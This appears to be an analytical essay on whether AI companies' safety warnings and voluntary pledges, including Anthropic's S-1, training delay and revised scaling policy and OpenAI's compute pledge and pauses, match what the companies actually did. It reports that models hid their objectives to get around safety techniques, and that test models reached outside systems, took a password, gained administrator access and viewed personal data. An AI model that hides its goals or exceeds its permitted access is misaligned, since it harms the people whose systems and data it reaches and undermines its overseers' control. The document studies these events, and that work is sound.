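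But warnings also have business benefits. Amodei wrote in his second essay that many of Anthropic's hires joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Researchers are scarce and expensive, so a reputation for caution is valuable. Philip Morris likewise found that people thought better of it when they learned it supported regulation. Whether a strategy is foolish also depends on what the company wants from it, and companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies anyway, so this argument is the weakest of the three.

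Even if Alexander is right about the danger and about Amodei's sincerity, the proposed rules could favor Anthropic. A worried executive will naturally think of safety in terms of what his own company does well, and may not notice that he is also describing its advantages over competitors.

### Whom the rules would burden

Anyone can examine the proposed rules, which Amodei described in more detail in his essay of 30 November. He proposed requiring developers to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. He also wrote that the government should be able to block risky training inside a company, as well as public releases.

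A waiting period would be an odd way to protect Anthropic's lead. It would apply to whichever company had just made a large advance, while a company a few months behind could keep working with its older models and catch up. If Anthropic expects to stay ahead, it should expect the rule to slow it more than most of its rivals.

His position on liability also goes against Anthropic's interests. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits. In April OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would have given that kind of protection. Anthropic had told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so it was asking to remain liable for harm it might not be able to insure. The cost to Anthropic is limited, though, because a company can't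 pay out more than it has.

Export controls are much better for Anthropic. Amodei endorsed three bills on advanced chips as part of his answer to the worry that China would overtake an American industry that slowed down. Restricting chips would hold back Chinese developers, which compete with Anthropic for customers. Many people with no stake in Anthropic accept his national security argument for the restrictions, but they are also the best candidate for a rule that serves both his principles and his company's revenue.

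All of this comes from an outline. Two months earlier, Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden state safety laws that Amodei now wanted to leave mostly alone. Karpf predicted in September that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they hindered the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, came out on 26 October. The threat of lawsuits makes a company more careful in this filing than in an essay, but it also gives the company a reason to list every risk its lawyers can think of, because investors can't easily sue over a risk they were told about.

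Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 covered risks. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure how well they were aligned.

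The word "existential" in the prospectus doesn't prove that Anthropic believes in the risk, because a cautious lawyer might have included it anyway. How much the filing emphasizes the risk is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If Anthropic were using danger to sell shares, it should have emphasized the danger more in the prospectus than anywhere else, but Mowshowitz thinks it emphasized the danger less there.

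That counts against the advertising theory, at least for investors. It is also unflattering to Anthropic, because it suggests the company was more alarming to the public than to the people buying its shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The existing one was never meant for the public, so its omissions are weak evidence of what Anthropic thinks, but a second one would make companies describe public dangers with similar care.

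The essays and the prospectus differ most on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all." According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes it the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not limit its pace unilaterally, apart from accepting evaluators. Both the essays and the prospectus can be honest, since a company can want a limit that binds everyone and still move fast until one exists. But the prospectus was the better evidence of what Anthropic would do without a law.

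The filing also disclosed specific, embarrassing incidents. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models reached outside computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a password, gained administrator privileges on another organization's system and looked at someone's personal data. Anthropic said that a misconfigured test had left the models connected to the internet, and that it had found no evidence they were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. Like the Hugging Face hack, these incidents are better evidence of danger than general statements about humanity's future.

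Investors also learned that they would have little power over these decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. So if Anthropic abandons its safety commitments, its leaders can't easily say that shareholders forced them to.

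### The training delay

On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. He also said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

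Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic would also try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. The company was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens.

Unlike the September essay, these measures restrict Anthropic even if no other company follows. But the delay did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and smaller research projects continued as before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

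Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Research did not stop, so the January model can presumably benefit from what Anthropic learns in the meantime. Both men could be right, because a company can lose customers during a six-week delay that gives the world little more time to prepare.

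Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, also modeled the waiting periods. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that developers maintain the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
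| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic adopted a wait between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everyone. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company loses ground by waiting only if its competitors don't wait too. Anthropic's own wait does show roughly how much delay it will accept by itself, which is far less than its critics want. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to set an example while leading the field also pushes its competitors to build superintelligent AI faster.

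The delay also may not have changed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but the embedded evaluators might be able to settle this if Anthropic let them say publicly whether the training run was ready to begin in November. Lying about it would also be riskier for Anthropic than it was a month earlier, because shareholders can now sue over misleading statements.

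Protecting the weights is also partly a commercial decision. A stolen model could help a competitor as well as terrorists or a hostile government, and the prospectus gave protecting intellectual property as a reason for a delay, either this one or an earlier one. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have waited for that reason alone. Moving senior researchers to alignment is harder to explain commercially, although customers also want models that follow instructions.

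### Why announce it after the sale?

Before investors had paid, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and hurt revenue. Anthropic did not say which model it had delayed or when, so this may or may not be the delay that Amodei announced in November.

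If the later announcement was about the same delay, investors could have known the main fact before they bought shares, and the announcement mostly added dates and an explanation. If it was about a different delay, Anthropic has delayed training twice. In that case, it could still have withheld news of the second delay until after the sale, since it had probably already dropped the November run from its schedule by the 19th.

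The timing also fits poorly with the advertising theory. If Anthropic thought that dramatic acts of caution would raise its share price, it should have announced this one before the sale, when the price determined how much money it raised. The two suspicions require opposite beliefs about investors, since Anthropic would have had reason to hide the delay only if it expected them to dislike it, and to advertise it only if it expected them to be impressed.

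Shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but the increase doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. They may have expected it to do little financial harm, or valued the reputation it would bring. The increase could also have come entirely from rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend. The company had not confirmed the breakthrough, and some experts doubted it.

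Criticism from people who care about AI safety is more likely to have influenced the date of the announcement, though Anthropic's leaders might have delayed the model anyway. Just before trading began, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several prominent researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months.

January will be a better test. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Like DuPont with its promise on CFCs, Anthropic will judge for itself whether the condition has been met. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless it publishes its requirements and how the model's security and alignment compared with them.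 Postponing again when a competitor is about to release a better model would be much harder to explain as publicity.

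## Voluntary pledges and what the companies then did

Amodei's remark that Anthropic could extend its training delay is one of the newest of many voluntary pledges by AI companies. Many of the older pledges have had time to succeed or fail, so comparing them with what the companies did is a fairly direct test of whether companies that speak up for safety also act more safely.

### The chemical industry's pledge

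The American chemical industry made a similar set of promises in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed chemical companies favorably, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program of principles and detailed codes that every member had to adopt. The codes required members to keep reducing waste but let each company decide by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

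King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members went on to pollute less. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

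Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly after 1990 than companies outside the program, but this result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, though few companies joined or left after 1990, so that comparison rested on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their emissions appear higher. But King and Lenox found no sign in any of their tests that members improved faster than nonmembers.

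The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully point to large reductions, even though nonmembers were reducing emissions at least as quickly. An AI company's list of safety measures is limited as evidence in the same way, because it doesn't show what the company would have done without the pledge.

The nuclear power industry's program seems to have worked better. King and Lenox credit this partly to the federal regulator behind it, which could inspect a plant and order it to shut down. Responsible Care later moved in that direction. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry said it had replaced the program's old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*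 that successful programs need impartial checks and some outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation.

One program is only weak evidence about how AI companies will behave, but it is still a good reason to doubt that joining a voluntary program, by itself, makes a company safer than its competitors.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included having outsiders test their models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft.

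*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company got a point for an item if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, came last at 13%.

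All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing nonpublic information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% or 23%. Wang and colleagues give both figures, apparently because they scored Palantir in two different ways.

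A low score is hard to interpret because a company might have good security but not want to describe it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their pledges. A high score can mislead too. Several companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images because none of their models produced any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

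Vague wording made the scoring harder. The two people scoring each item initially agreed 76% of the time, and they had to decide for themselves what "advancing privacy" required. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group like the nonmembers in the chemical study, so the scores can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior.

Readers can still compare them with what each company said about legislation. The table adds a later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded companies' safety practices.

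| Company | Position on SB 1047 in 2024 | White House score | Index score in 2026, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned in favor after amendments | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | 83% | 2.28 |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | 77% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Serious concerns | 67% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Musk in favor | Did not sign | 0.65 |

Support for the bill did not reliably predict either score. Anthropic did well on both, but OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, scored slightly higher than Anthropic on the White House commitments, and xAI received a failing grade in 2026 although its owner had supported the bill. The index is also slightly circular, because companies' positions on regulation are one of its 37 indicators. Its section on risk assessment avoids that problem by grading the tests companies have run instead of their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got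 a C+ there, while Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−.

### The Seoul pledge and California's law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The pledge was easy to keep, had a deadline, and could be checked by anyone. The deadline seems to have had some effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) lists a draft framework from xAI dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

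METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts only 12 companies that have published a frontier AI safety policy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that two signatories of the pledge, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the French developer Mistral, had still not published one. Neither company faced a penalty under the pledge for missing the deadline.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do both. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law, based on one sentence in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required extra protections against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was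 the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released it without those protections.

OpenAI replied that it needed the protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but a company that can wait to explain a promise until it applies has a lot of room to choose a convenient meaning. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods and was relying on substitutes for one.

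In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on losing control of its models, and had not done so (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). California was already investigating the Hugging Face hack, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general sued the company over what he called deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

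These are accusations, and watchdogs choose which companies to examine, so a competitor they haven't accused may not have complied either. The lawsuit could be more informative than any scorecard if it forces OpenAI to release internal documents, as litigation did with the tobacco companies. Without such documents, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses only internally, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them.

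### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause development and release if those safeguards weren't ready in time. The company later called the policy a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection.

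Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces how that exception grew. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to regulate.

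On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer promises a pause. The new version keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. It now lists stronger security, designed to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a promise to make a detailed safety case before using models that could do the work of its junior researchers.

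The new policy added some duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It must also publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and report its progress toward them. An outside reviewer has to examine a risk report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version.

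Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need, such as security that could withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. Anthropic also said in the new policy that if it paused while less careful companies continued, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

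Twelve days before the change, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors who pay that much want growth, and a promise to stop work is awkward for a company that has to deliver it. The timing alone is weak evidence that investor pressure led to the change, because Anthropic raises money often and must have been working on such a long policy well before the deal closed. The money also made ordinary safeguards easier to afford, but did not address the problem of competitors continuing during a pause.

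#### A broken promise or an open revision?

Critics can reasonably call Anthropic's withdrawal of the pledge a broken promise. The pledge mattered most when competitors would not stop, because Anthropic would lose little by keeping it if everyone stopped together. Anthropic cited its competitors as a reason to withdraw the pledge, so it dropped the pledge in exactly the situation it was for. Williams and Freund add that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

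On the other reading, Anthropic changed its policy in public, before it had to act on the old one, and explained why. Williams and Freund lean this way after an initially negative reaction. In their view, Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk. They prefer a company that admits what it won't do, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

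Anthropic was less open about the revision than this account suggests. Its announcement explains the problems with the old policy at length but never mentions pausing. Readers had to learn what had changed about pausing from the policy itself or from a separate post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and called the move away from an implied promise to pause its biggest change.

Anthropic does not appear to have broken the old policy while it was in force, so "withdrawn" is probably the most accurate word. The difference between a withdrawn promise and a broken one is small for someone who had relied on it to forecast what Anthropic would do in a dangerous race. Anthropic had given a better forecast five months earlier, when it endorsed SB 53 and warned that companies might cut back their safety programs to compete.

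Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation. In June Anthropic did propose letting the government block models, but the draft bill it showed Congress that autumn made that power hard to use.

#### What the old policy produced

The policy did lead to some safeguards. To meet its own standard for more dangerous models, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. It put these and stronger security into effect in May 2025. Classifiers cost money to run and can block harmless questions, so Anthropic had commercial reasons not to use them. It adopted the safeguards without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

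Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards. That is plausible, because a fixed requirement gives safety staff a rule to cite when a product team wants to launch, but Anthropic might have built some of them anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and some companies adopted similar classifiers. A pledge can therefore do some good even if the company later withdraws its most demanding part.

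### OpenAI's computing power and its pauses

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for use over four years. This was a fixed amount, though people often describe it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

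The team apparently never received even that. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it and never came close to providing the 20%. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Fortune's other sources supported his account.

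OpenAI could still argue that it hasn't broken the promise, since the four years don't end until July 2027 and other teams also work on alignment. Only the company has the figures that would settle the dispute. It could have avoided the dispute by reporting every few months how much computing power the team used.

OpenAI gave itself an exception like Anthropic's. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

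These conditions make the clause narrower than its critics sometimes suggest, although OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The requirement to announce the change is the most useful condition, because outsiders could notice if OpenAI ignored it. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

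Axios reported that on 18 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

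Earlier that month, Lehane had promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not safeguard. The September pause is some evidence that he meant it. OpenAI went eleven days without training or testing its best models while its competitors kept working, which must have delayed its research and cost it money. The pause was shorter than the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November, but it covered more of the company's frontier work.

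Both OpenAI pauses followed visible failures that the company could try to fix quickly. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI would stop again if another model escaped. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year if researchers could not tell whether a model was safe and waiting might let a competitor take the lead.

OpenAI has also sometimes done more than it had promised. In mid-2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, but about two months later it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. An observer who looked only at its written commitments would have expected less disclosure.

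### Changes that readers could miss

Google DeepMind's framework includes a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of what would count. A later version refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates." Zhu points out that DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened." The revision may have improved other thresholds, but it made this one harder for an outsider to apply. If AI research moved 80% faster, a reader of the old text could at least compare that figure with a doubling.

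Zhu looked for such changes across twelve revisions of companies' frameworks. Leaving aside newly added promises, 75% of the significant changes weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The table shows four of the larger revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Clearly announced |
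|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 of 86 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 of 32 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 of 81 |

Anthropic and OpenAI look very similar on voluntary pledges, despite their different records on legislation. Meta, which has opposed most safety bills, added far more promises than it weakened, but it started with a thinner framework, so it may partly have been catching up.

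The counts give a small wording change the same weight as a dropped promise to pause, so they are a poor measure of how much safety a company gave up. Different versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding and the later checks, and only Zhu reviewed the results. Their codes often differed on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only hinted at it. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose. People who write a summary tend to describe the additions they worked on and may not notice every sentence that was removed.

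### Which pledges held

The pledges differ in how much they cost to keep, whether they had a deadline and whether outsiders could check them.

| Pledge | Cost | Deadline | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House) | Low | None | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low | February 2025 | Yes | 12 of 20 companies did |
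| Stronger protection against biological weapons (Anthropic) | Moderate | When a model became dangerous enough | Partly | In place since May 2025 |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready (Anthropic) | Very high | When a model became dangerous enough | Partly | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| 20% of 2023 computing power for alignment (OpenAI) | High | July 2027 | No | Reportedly not delivered |

The burden a pledge placed on a company explains these results better than the other two features. Companies mostly kept the easy pledges, while the two most burdensome ones fared worst. But keeping an easy pledge is weak evidence about a company's character, since a careless company would probably have kept it too. Anthropic's biological safeguards are more informative because they placed some burden on the company, and Anthropic could have argued that its models were not dangerous enough to need them.

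A company can also keep a commitment that costs it money. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic meant those limits. It is weaker evidence that the limits work, because when reporters later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that killed civilians, he said he did not know how the military had used the system.

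Eight companies publicly missed the Seoul pledge's deadline, which shows that a deadline and an easy check are not always enough to make companies keep a pledge. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can also impose a penalty, and SB 53 now provides a penalty for large developers in California. The law's weakness is that each company still writes the framework it has to follow, and can change it.

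Companies seem more likely to rewrite a burdensome promise than to break it openly. Anyone relying on one should therefore consider whether it will still be in place when it is needed, and watch for revisions as closely as for violations. SB 53 requires a large developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Zhu recommends also requiring a list of every significant change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but did not for version 3.0.
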